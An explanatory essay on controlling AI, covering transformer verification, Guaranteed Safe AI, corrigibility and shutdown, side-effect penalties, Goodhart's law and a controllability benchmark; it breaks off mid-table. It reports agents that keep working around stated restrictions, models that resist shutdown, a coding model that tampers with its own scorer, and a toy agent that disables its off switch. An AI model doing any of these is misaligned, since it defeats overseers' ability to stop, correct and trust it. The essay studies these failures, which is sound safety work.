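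Language models use a design called the transformer, which can be much harder to verify. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), Bergsträßer and colleagues study a simplified kind in which each position in the text draws information from only one other position at a time. They prove that deciding whether two such transformers always behave alike is *EXPSPACE-complete*, which means the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the transformers in the worst case. They also cite a proof that verification is undecidable for the kind of attention chatbots use, if the precision of the numbers is finite but has no fixed limit. Real chatbots use numbers with fixed precision, so that proof does not apply to them directly.

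These are worst cases, and the networks people use may be easier to verify. Researchers have spent a decade improving verifiers for feed-forward networks, in which information flows straight from input to output, and they test these verifiers in a yearly competition. But transformers "remain largely out of reach", according to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. A hospital therefore has no practical way to get a proof that covers everything its chatbot might say.

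External filters don't require verifying the network, but Großmann cites a proof by Ball and colleagues (2026) that no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt or reply for every possible model.

### Code that carries its own proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a way to avoid verifying most neural networks. An AI that nobody trusts or understands could write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. A small, reliable checker would examine the proof, and the hardware would refuse to run the program if the proof failed. This works because a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, and no AI, however intelligent, could produce a valid proof of a false statement. Computer scientists call a program with such a proof *proof-carrying code*, an idea George Necula developed in the 1990s.

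Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the programs people run in this way to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, because language models look too messy inside to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI tools would turn these into code. This might work well for a program that schedules appointments, but it is less clear that it would work for a chatbot. Tegmark and Omohundro note that chatbots and machine translators outperform anything people know how to code, so the plan depends on extracting knowledge that nobody has yet written down.

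They suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. As an example of poor security, they mention that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years. A proof that the missiles would launch only with the correct code could have been valid throughout that time.

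### The three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name *Guaranteed Safe AI* for a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Without a world model, the verifier could prove things only about the system's outputs, not about their effects.

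The earlier drug example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a learned system chooses an hourly dose, and a simple program reduces any dose above 1 unit to 1. In the world model, half the drug leaves the blood each hour, so an amount x becomes 0.5x + u after a dose u. The specification is that the blood must never contain more than 2 units. If it contains at most 2 now, in an hour it will contain at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. So a patient who starts within the limit will stay within it throughout the treatment. The proof covers every sequence of doses and doesn't require anyone to understand how the learned system chooses them.

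Dalrymple and colleagues rank the versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. Specifications range from level 0, which is none, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. The limit of 2 units belongs at level 3, which is for hand-written rules about a few easily expressed properties. Level 7 would completely describe what full control is supposed to achieve. World models range from unexamined assumptions, through models that experts have audited, to models proved to follow from the laws of physics. Ordinary testing ranks near the bottom of the scale for verifiers because testers can miss serious failures. ChatGPT's developers tested it for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

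### Where the programme stands

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, published a plan based on these ideas in early 2024. It has £59 million in funding, and Dalrymple was its first director. The original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, for example by balancing a power grid. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

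AI then advanced faster than the plan had assumed. ARIA cancelled a competition for teams to develop specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models seemed likely to acquire most of the necessary skills soon, Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The agency moved the £18 million it had set aside for the competition to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It also cut a planned round of funding for uses such as power grids, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page. ARIA had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but now considers that hope disproved.

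In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. It now focuses on cybersecurity, and ARIA accepts applications for that work on a rolling basis, according to its *Funded projects* page. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between pieces of critical infrastructure.

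Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. An earlier American programme showed that software with a proof of correctness could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Such proofs used to take enormous human work, which AI may greatly reduce. But a firewall is ordinary software, and engineers can state precisely much of what it should do. Verifying one with AI would therefore show that AI can reduce the work of writing proofs, but it would not show that anyone can verify a chatbot.

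Ammann hopes to extend the work later to systems that contain neural networks, such as a controller for a power grid. An AI would search for a *certificate* instead of analysing the whole network directly. A certificate is a compact mathematical object that guarantees the property and is much easier to check than to find. A very simple example is the rule that a drug level of at most 2 always leads to another level of at most 2.

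### One system and all systems

Gumbau Mezquita uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue that Melo and colleagues' finite systems do not restore a general guarantee. The theorem concerns statements in first-order logic, a formal language built from phrases such as "for every" and "there is". Some statements are true of every finite collection of things but not of every infinite one. Every finite queue has a last person, for example, but an endless queue does not. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the statements that are true of every finite collection, so none can decide whether any given statement is one of them.

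The proof uses the halting problem. For any program, one can write a statement that describes a complete run as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each piece of memory. The first row contains the input, each later row follows from the one before, and the program stops in the last row. Some finite grid fits this description exactly when the program halts, so "no grid fits" is true of every finite collection exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm that could list every statement true of all finite collections would therefore eventually identify every program that never halts. One could then decide whether any program halts by running it while checking the list, but no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

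The theorem still allows any single finite system to be checked in principle, though Gumbau Mezquita notes that even chess has too many positions, about 10⁴⁴, for any computer to go through. The paper also argues that an AI that rewrites itself needs the universal guarantee, because its next version could be any finite system.

No single method can settle every statement about all finite systems, but people can still prove many such statements individually. For example, Melo and colleagues' judge guarantees acceptable outputs from any network that halts, whatever its size. The guarantee therefore holds however the network is rewritten, as long as the network still halts and the AI cannot alter the judge. Gumbau Mezquita regards measures of this kind as sacrifices, because each limits how the system can change, slows checking or makes the guarantee less exact. That is a fair description, but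 a hospital may be glad to accept these limitations in return for the guarantee.

### When the proof is right and the patient is harmed

Another objection is that a proof about tokens or a modelled world does not cover harm in the real world. Suppose a patient's kidneys work badly, so that 80% of the drug remains after an hour instead of 50%. Hourly doses of 1 unit bring the level to 1, then 1.8, then 2.44, which is over the limit. If the doses continue, the level will approach 5. The proof contains no mistake, but it does not apply to this patient because it assumes that 50% of the drug remains.

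Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model allows for anything from 50% to 80% of the drug to remain, the proof holds only for doses up to 0.4 units, since 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 = 2. Both kinds of patient are then safe, but one with healthy kidneys can never build up more than 0.8 units, which may be too little to help. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour the same way. The model would list everything people might do, and the verifier would check each possibility. For a medical chatbot, the list would have to include patients who misread the advice or swallow the whole bottle. Few useful replies are safe in all these cases.

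They also propose checking the model against events while the system runs. After two doses, the model predicts at most 1.5 units in the blood of a patient who started with none. If a blood test showed 1.8, the error in the model would be found before the third dose took the patient over the limit. The system would then need a safe backup, since switching off is not always safe.

Small errors in the model can add up. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and this lower bound shrinks as n grows. Guarantees for a limited period, followed by a new check, are therefore much easier to justify than permanent ones.

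Some critics think the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI could pose a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This does not quite follow, because a verifier has to cover everything that could go wrong, not just understand one plan that works, as an attacker does. Their better answer is that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that other people can challenge them.

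Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that existing theories are extremely accurate under familiar conditions, and that a specification can require a system to stay within them. Hardware flaws are a more immediate problem. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. For this reason, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) advises assessors of a proof to examine how closely the verified model matches the system as built.

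Even a perfect world model would not make up for a poor specification. In the earlier example, the body turned some of the drug into a by-product, which settled at three times the level of the drug. A patient held at the permitted 2 units of the drug would end up with 6 units of by-product, which the specification does not cover. The designers could add a limit for the by-product, but they would have to know that it mattered. Großmann describes an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work looks harmless today but could become dangerous if a new pathogen turned out to use almost the same interaction.

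Broad words such as "harm" are even harder to formalise. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. They could also use a measurable proxy for harm, but the proxy may stop correlating with harm once a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

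Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully. The specification for a locked computer fits in a sentence. Dalrymple and colleagues also list a medical diagnosis agent as a possible application. Its specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and its world model covers the human body and its environment. Nobody has yet written either in a form that a verifier could use.

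## The view that control over a few well-chosen things is enough

Some researchers think people could control AI in much the same way that nurses keep many patients safe. Nobody has written a complete specification of good medical care, but nurses watch a few signs, such as pulse, temperature and blood oxygen, and act when one goes out of range. Amo Alonso and Pavone base their version of this argument on engineering. Engineers in the mid-twentieth century could not fully work out how a jet engine or a chemical reactor would behave, but they made these machines dependable by measuring a few important quantities during operation and correcting them through feedback.

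The controller of a jet engine, for instance, measures shaft speed and gas temperature many times a second and adjusts the flow of fuel. It doesn't need to calculate the path of the air past every blade. The method works because engineers know how engines fail. An engine that spins too fast or gets too hot will break, so limits on speed and temperature prevent many failures. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways language models fail, so the argument depends on finding quantities that could be limited to prevent many of those failures.

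### Four levels at which to intervene

Amo Alonso and Pavone divide a generative model, one that produces text, images or actions, into four nested processes. At the *token* level, each word in the text draws information from the words before it. Designers influence this process by choosing the model's structure, which determines, for example, how quickly a distant word's influence fades. At the *depth* level, the text passes through a stack of layers, each of which transforms a large set of numbers called activations. A controller can read these numbers after one layer and change them before the next.

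The *generation* level is the loop that adds tokens to the reply one at a time. Controllers at this level, such as constrained decoding, use the unfinished reply to influence the choice of the next token. At the *interaction* level, the finished reply leaves the system, and whatever comes back becomes part of the next input. The controller at this level is a person or program that writes the next prompt.

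The depth level offers the closest parallel to a thermostat. The sensor is a formula, fitted to examples in advance, that turns the activations h into a reading ζ of one feature, such as how negative the text is:

ζ = w·h + b.

The user chooses a permitted range for the reading. If the reading is inside the range, the controller does nothing. Otherwise it makes the smallest change to h that brings the reading back to the edge of the range. Suppose h is (3, 1), w is (1, 2), b is 0 and the upper limit is 4. The reading is 3 + 2 = 5, which is above the limit. The smallest sufficient correction is (−0.2, −0.4), which changes h to (2.8, 0.6) and the reading to 2.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 4. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

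In experiments that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe, this method made the output of Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, less negative and kept it about as natural. It also slowed down a simulated robot without making it fail more often. But the correction guarantees only that the sensor's reading stays in range, so if the sensor scores sarcasm as praise, the text can stay negative.

They consider the interaction level the hardest to control. A controller there can only send prompts and read replies, and cannot see or set the state of the world that the replies affect. They compare control at this level to the "brake pedal" that people want for AI, and think it should be the last line of defence, because the inner processes have already finished by the time a new prompt arrives. They also point out that researchers have designed and tested controllers for one level at a time. A correction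 at one level changes the conditions at the others, and nobody has yet combined controllers for all four levels into one system.

### Flocks, weapons and stop signals

A shepherd with a dog can move a flock to another field without controlling every sheep. Chin and colleagues use this example to argue that someone can control a goal without controlling everything that contributes to it. Similarly, a delivery company sets routes and offers bonuses for meeting targets, but leaves the driving to the drivers. Giving up control at one level can even improve it at another, as when a manager lets skilled staff choose their own methods for a difficult problem.

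The shepherd needs so little control because all that matters is where the flock as a whole ends up. If one sheep had an infectious disease, the shepherd would have to control that sheep. Similarly, a doctor who controls a drug but not its by-product has enough control only if the by-product is harmless.

People who debate autonomous weapons have also asked how much control is enough. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term *meaningful human control* in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which notes that the term still has no universally accepted definition. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions that any definition should include.

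The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. A weapon that met this condition would hold its fire if children were at the target, and would change its behaviour if they left and a legitimate reason to attack remained. The *tracing* condition requires every outcome to be traceable to at least one person who helped to design or operate the system. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for it because they chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot who cannot override an automatic system in an emergency may be at fault for not checking it before the flight. If the pilot had no way to check it, the fault may lie with the designers.

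Neither condition requires a person to approve every action, but a person's presence alone is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control. Tracking is far more demanding than keeping a temperature in range. A system that responded correctly to every relevant reason in every situation would be close to fully controlled, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to settle for a reasonable level of reliability. They also point out that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends.

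Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, propose a standard that is easier to test. They call an AI system controllable if people can reliably stop, override, redirect or restrict it while it runs, and if it remains useful when they don't intervene. Such a system must give control signals priority over its task and stop in time. The signals must be binding and stay in force over many steps, and people must be able to inspect the decisions afterwards.

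Li and colleagues tested agents on 900 risky tasks, each with a safety condition and a forbidden result. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use tools, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. They continued towards the forbidden result in 63% of the tasks. Two sets of additional safety skills reduced this only to 58% and 59%. When the forbidden result was information about an organisation's internal systems, the rate was at least 90% with or without the additional skills. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to reach the same result.

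These figures do not measure how often agents ignore people in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues built the tasks from prompts designed to cause failures. The score also combines two different faults, ignoring a signal to stop and helping with a harmful request. The safeguards they tested were skills that the agent itself used. They recommend a separate layer of software that every action must pass through, but did not test one.

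### An off switch

If people could control only one thing about an AI system, they might choose whether it runs at all. Someone who can always switch a system off can limit the damage from mistakes that nobody predicted. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, such as shutting it down or changing its preferences. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the engineering task as building an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and colleagues also wanted any systems the agent builds to obey the button.

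A simple example shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone presses its shutdown button first. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance of that. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 7 points. If it disables the button, losing 1 point for doing so, it can expect 9. An agent that maximises its expected points will therefore disable the button.

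Designers could instead reward the agent for being shut down. With a reward of exactly 10 points, it gets 10 points whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no reason to give up a point to disable the button. With a reward of 12, it would try to get someone to press the button. Even the right reward gives it no reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues analysed several scoring rules, found none that met all their requirements, and described the problem as "wide-open".

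Thornley showed that the difficulty extends beyond particular scoring rules. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the six assumptions behind this result, including that the agent has transitive preferences (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and plans by reasoning backwards from the final outcomes. Under these assumptions, an agent that expects to achieve more by running will try to prevent shutdown, and one that expects to achieve more by stopping will try to cause it. Thornley has since proposed training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, while still preferring to do well rather than badly in a run of any given length.

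A different approach makes the agent unsure what people want. In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Suppose the agent gives an action a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. An agent that wants to help therefore benefits from having an off switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a similar game.

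The benefit of asking depends on the agent's uncertainty and the person's judgement. If the agent were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by asking. If the person decided wrongly 40% of the time, asking would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, the same as acting at once.

### A proof of corrigibility and its price

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent with five separate scores and doesn't rely on uncertainty. The scores reward the agent, in order of priority, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact on anything else, and doing its task. The more important scores have much larger weights.

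For example, suppose that deferring has a weight of 7 and the task a weight of 1, and ignore the other three scores. The score for deferring is 1 if the agent waits for permission and −1 if it does not, and the score for the task is between −1 and 1. Waiting gives the agent a total of at least 7 − 1 = 6, and acting without permission gives it at most −7 + 1 = −6, so waiting always scores higher, whatever the result on the task.

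For a single decision, Nayebi proves that such an agent always waits for permission, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. The person has to judge every action, which is a heavy burden. Nayebi also proves that the arrangement benefits people on average, but only if the person blocks every action that looks worse than shutting down, and if switching the agent off does no harm on average. Without such assumptions, an obedient agent can do harm if its overseer makes bad decisions, and an agent that ignores its overseer can do good.

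Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that take many steps, create other agents and learn their scores imperfectly, but the theorem as stated applies only to very short-sighted agents. Let γ be the value the agent places on a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now, and let M be the largest total score it can get in one step. The theorem requires certain safety margins to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), so that no later gain could make it worth breaking a rule now. But one of these margins is never larger than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which means γ < 1/9. Larger weights don't help because M grows with them. Such an agent would care almost nothing about results ten steps away, so it would be little use for a week's work.

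Other designs also depend on certain conditions. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, adds a safety layer to an agent and proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". The agent has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, but strong enough outside forces could still break it. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, explores making shutdown the AI's own goal. If such a system got hold of its off switch, it would shut itself down. Until then, however, it might misbehave to make people switch it off.

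Current language models do not neatly maximise points, so these theorems do not predict what they will do. But the models can still resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of agents' work into shutdown tests, cites a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which unfinished tasks led some leading models to resist.

### What a working switch leaves uncontrolled

Developers can sometimes switch off a model without its cooperation, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can stop serving it. Amo Alonso and Pavone report that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered a major AI laboratory to disable two of its leading models after evidence of a possible way round their safeguards. Corrigibility matters most when a system can interfere with a shutdown, for example by copying itself elsewhere or persuading its operators to wait.

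Even a perfect switch is, in Ashby's terms, a controller with only two responses. It can stop a chatbot from giving bad advice but cannot make it give good advice. Two responses are enough only if either running or stopping the system is safe, and for a car on a motorway both may be dangerous.

A switch also cannot undo what has already happened. If a widely used chatbot gives dangerous advice 40 times a day and the developer takes three days to notice, the chatbot will have given such advice 120 times before anyone uses the switch.

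Nayebi's agent, which must ask before each action, gives people more control than an ordinary off switch because someone who rejects one proposal and waits for another can influence what the system does, not just whether it continues. But that person can choose only among the proposals the system makes, and has to understand each one well enough to predict its effects.

### The system's goals

If developers could set a system's goals exactly, they might need to control little else, because those goals could influence every output, including responses to situations nobody foresaw. A medical chatbot with a good doctor's goals for its patients would warn them about seizures even without a rule to do so. But developers can influence a system's goals only indirectly, through the training data and the reward, and its behaviour in training does not show which goals it has acquired.

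Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work well, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in the background of the wolf pictures and not in the husky pictures. The researchers who built it had chosen the pictures to produce this flaw. Looking for wolves and looking for snow give the same answers on those pictures, but different answers for a husky in the snow, which none of the pictures showed.

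A system can perform perfectly in training and still act in many different ways elsewhere. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe any situation a system can face, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations, and the system must choose between two actions in each. It trains on 1,000 of them and always chooses correctly. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to act in the remaining 24, all consistent with its training record. Networks learn some rules more easily than others, so training doesn't select among these at random, but the easiest rule may be wrong. For example, an image classifier may learn to look for snow in the background instead of the shape of an animal's muzzle, because snow is easier to detect.

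More examples help if they separate the right goal from the wrong ones. A few pictures of huskies in the snow would have exposed the flaw in the wolf detector. Separating "give good advice" from "give advice that reviewers approve of" is much harder, because developers use reviewers to decide which advice is good. Wherever the reviewers are wrong, training rewards the advice they approve of and penalises good advice.

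Even someone who knew what a system would do in every situation might not know its goals, because actions also depend on beliefs. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose may not care about the patient, or it may wrongly believe the dose is safe. An agent that always asks for permission may value permission, or it may expect a penalty for acting without it. The difference matters if the agent's beliefs change, for instance if it comes to think nobody is watching. A language model may also have no single stable goal and may behave as though it had different goals in different conversations.

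These arguments show that good behaviour in training does not prove good goals, but whether training usually produces bad goals is a question for experiments on models' goals and character. Even if a system's goals were perfect, developers would still need the other forms of control. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, people in control must be able to change their goals as well as reach them. If developers gave a system exactly the right goals for today but could never revise them, they would lose control as soon as their own aims changed. So a system's goals can be a lasting point of control only if the system is also corrigible.

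### A penalty on side effects

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to free some space on a full server. The request doesn't mention the backups, the program that sends appointment reminders, the staff's passwords or the other computers on the network. Everyone at the hospital would agree that the agent should leave these alone, but only once somebody had thought of them. If the agent's reward depends only on free space, it will sacrifice any of them for a slightly higher reward. The hospital could add a rule for each, but it would never know whether the list was complete.

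Instead of listing everything, designers can penalise the agent for changing too much. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2020, measures change by how much an action affects what the agent could go on to achieve. Nayebi uses a version of it for the fourth of the five scores. The designers choose several auxiliary goals, which the agent does not actually pursue. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for that goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

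Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

The agent maximises its task reward minus λ times this penalty, where λ determines how cautious it is. Suppose the hospital example has three auxiliary goals: restoring lost records, sending reminders and storing new scans. The table gives invented values of Q for each.

| Action | Restore records | Send reminders | Store scans | Penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
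| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete old logs | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Delete the backups | 0 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Take over another department's server | 14 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 12 |

With no penalty, the agent takes over the other server because doing so earns the highest task reward. With λ = 1, deleting old logs scores 6 − 1 = 5, taking over the server scores 1, and deleting the backups scores −1. The agent therefore deletes the logs, as the hospital would wish, although nobody wrote a rule about backups or other servers. The absolute value is important here because it makes the formula penalise gains in power as well as losses, and the other server would make the agent better at all three auxiliary goals.

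The result depends on λ. At 0.1, taking over the server is again the best choice, with a score of 10.9. At 10, even deleting the logs scores −4, so the agent does nothing. The designers have to find a value in between, and the right one may differ from task to task.

The penalty can also penalize an effect the hospital wants. Deleting the logs incurs one point because it makes more room for scans, which may be why the hospital wanted the space. The penalty also does not count harms that leave the auxiliary goals unaffected. If the logs are the only record of who has opened patients' files, deleting them could ruin an investigation, but none of the three goals depends on them. Adding goals would cover more harms, but nobody could be sure that the goals covered every important one.

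A cleverer agent could exploit a gap in the formula. Suppose it starts a program that will delete the backups tomorrow unless the agent cancels it. Today the agent could still cancel the program and restore any records, so Q hardly changes and the penalty is close to zero. Tomorrow the agent does nothing, which always has a penalty of zero because the formula compares doing nothing with itself. The program deletes the backups, and the agent gets 10 points of task reward with almost no penalty.

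Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. If the server were about to overheat and destroy the records, an agent that turned on the cooling would incur a penalty of 10 for raising its ability to restore them from 0 to 10. A strong penalty for changing a patient's prospects would likewise discourage a medical chatbot from giving good advice.

### Optimising the wrong measure

All these methods control something designers can measure, in the hope that this will also control what they cannot measure. The main objection, based on Goodhart's law, is that optimising a few measured quantities may shift harm to unmeasured ones.

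Suppose a medical chatbot writes replies of ten sentences, of which x reassure the patient and 10 − x give information. Patients rate a reply by how many reassuring sentences it has, so the rating is x. The real benefit is x(10 − x), because patients ignore information from a cold reply and gain nothing from reassurance alone.

| Rating | Informative sentences | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
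| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If training starts at a rating of 2, the benefit at first rises with the rating, and a developer who checked at this stage would conclude that the rating was a good measure. Past a rating of 5, every further increase makes the replies less useful, and the highest-rated reply contains no information.

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe an experiment in which a model was learning to write code and could alter the program that scored its work. At first it tried to tamper with the program and failed. It then turned to solving the problems properly, but went back to tampering once that raised its score more than improving its solutions did. While it was working on the problems properly, its score would have been a fair measure of its ability.

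Developers often limit such effects by penalising a model for moving too far from a trusted earlier version. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that the penalty limits the drift but does not fix the measure. In the chatbot example, a limit that happened to stop training at a rating of 5 would give the best possible result, but the developer could not tell from the ratings where to set it.

Defenders of partial control can reply that a thermostat keeps an office's temperature within a range rather than making it as hot as possible. Goodhart's law is much less of a problem for this kind of controller than for one that maximises. If the hospital asked for a rating between 4 and 6, the benefit would never fall below 24. The depth-level controller also works this way, leaving the activations alone while the reading is in range.

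This reply is persuasive when people know a suitable range and the system isn't being optimized to meet the requirement in ways they didn't intend. In the chatbot example, a response with five reassuring sentences and five false ones would also get a rating of 5. In an engine, physics keeps the connection between heat and damage the same from one flight to the next, and nothing pushes the engine toward producing misleading temperature readings. But training changes a learned system in whatever way raises its score, which can include breaking the connection between the measure and what people care about. Sensors not used in training are therefore more trustworthy than the reward, but only until developers start training the system to satisfy them.

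## How much of a generative model's output users can control

Developers can retrain a model or correct its activations, but most users of chatbots and image generators can only type requests. Emily Cheng and colleagues at Apple built *GenCtrl* to measure how much control these requests give people. They tested small models on simple requests, such as writing a story of a given formality or drawing a given number of objects. Control varied greatly with the model, the request and the wording.

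### A conversation as a control process

In the toolkit, a conversation starts from an opening text x₀, such as a greeting, and at each turn the user supplies an input u and the model replies. A *readout map* h then measures the aspect of the reply x that the user wants to control, giving y = h(x). For length, h counts the characters. For formality, h is a second neural network that scores only how formal the text is, from 0 (very casual) to 1 (very formal).

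Each opening has its own reachable set, which here consists of measurements. Strictly, a value is controllable only if users can reach it from every opening, so a single opening could rule out a value that users can reach from all the others. The Apple researchers therefore use the *α-controllable set*, which contains the values that users can reach from at least a share 1 − α of openings. For example, if users can get a five-word sentence from three of four openings, five words is in the set for α = 0.25 but not for α = 0.1, which the experiments use.

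A formality score can take any value between 0 and 1, but a model can write only a finite number of different replies of a given length, so possibly none of them scores exactly one third. The researchers therefore divide the range into ten bins and accept a result within 0.1 of the target.

### Estimating control by sampling

Nobody can work out a large model's reachable set from its parameters, so the toolkit estimates it from conversations:

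1. Draw an opening at random.
2. Draw a request at random, run the conversation for a fixed number of turns, and note which bin the last reply falls in.
3. Do this m times. The bins that came up form the estimated reachable set for that opening.
4. Repeat for k openings, and keep only the bins that came up for all of them.

To choose m, suppose there are N bins, and ignore any bin that comes up in less than a share p of conversations. The chance that m conversations all miss a given one of the remaining bins is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance that they miss at least one of them is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, it is enough that

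m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N)/log(1 − p)).

With ten bins, δ = 0.05 and p = 1/10, the second term is log(0.005)/log(0.9) = 50.3, so each opening needs 51 conversations. The researchers set p at 0.05, which raises the number to 104. When they checked the formula on one model, about 40 conversations were enough, so the formula is conservative.

A second formula gives the number of openings. With the researchers' settings, the two formulas require roughly 60 openings and 200 conversations per opening, or about 12,500 conversations to test one aspect of one model.

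The fourth step is stricter than the definition of the α-controllable set. When α is 0.1, a value that users can reach from 95% of openings belongs in the set, but the chance that they can reach it from all 60 random openings is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The method can therefore leave out values that belong, contrary to a footnote in the paper, so its findings that a model is controllable are more reliable than its findings that a model is not.

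### Asking for a level of formality

The main experiment used three language models with three or four billion parameters: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Each model had to write a story with a given percentage of formality. After each attempt, an automatic message told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal, repeated the target and gave the score. The experiment had two versions, one with the request alone and one with five short examples before it, ranging from 0% to 100% formality.

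Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns, and all three leaned towards formal text. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that the controllable set for Gemma3-4B still covered barely half the range. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Examples without feedback helped Qwen and Gemma more than five turns of feedback without examples, while the opposite was true of SmolLM3-3B.

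Full control in this sense does not require the model to deliver the formality the user asked for. The researchers measured that separately, as *calibration*. Qwen3-4B had the best calibration of the three models, with a typical error of 0.09 when it had examples.

Feedback often failed to bring the models closer to the target, and many replies overshot it. In one conversation the target was 96.31%, and Qwen3-4B's first four attempts scored 99.72%, 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%. After each one, Qwen received a message that the story was too formal. From the second attempt on, it changed only the end of one stiff sentence, from "at once" to "immediately" to "without delay" and then back to "at once". These misses fall within the study's tolerance and count as successes. Still, Qwen barely moved closer to the target even though it had the target, its latest score and the direction of the error.

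It did better with a target of 25.65%. Its first reply, a complaint about the weather adapted from one of the examples, scored 12.27%, and its second scored 25.24%.

The researchers also compared Qwen models of different sizes, without giving them examples. The controllable share of the range rose steadily from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Calibration improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion, and levelled off somewhere between 4 and 8 billion. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing at random. These models are all far smaller than those behind leading chatbots, so the trend may not continue at that scale.

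### Numbers, lengths and pictures

Results on one request did little to predict results on another. The table shows how much of the range was controllable when the models had five examples and up to five turns.

| Request | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | not all | all | all |
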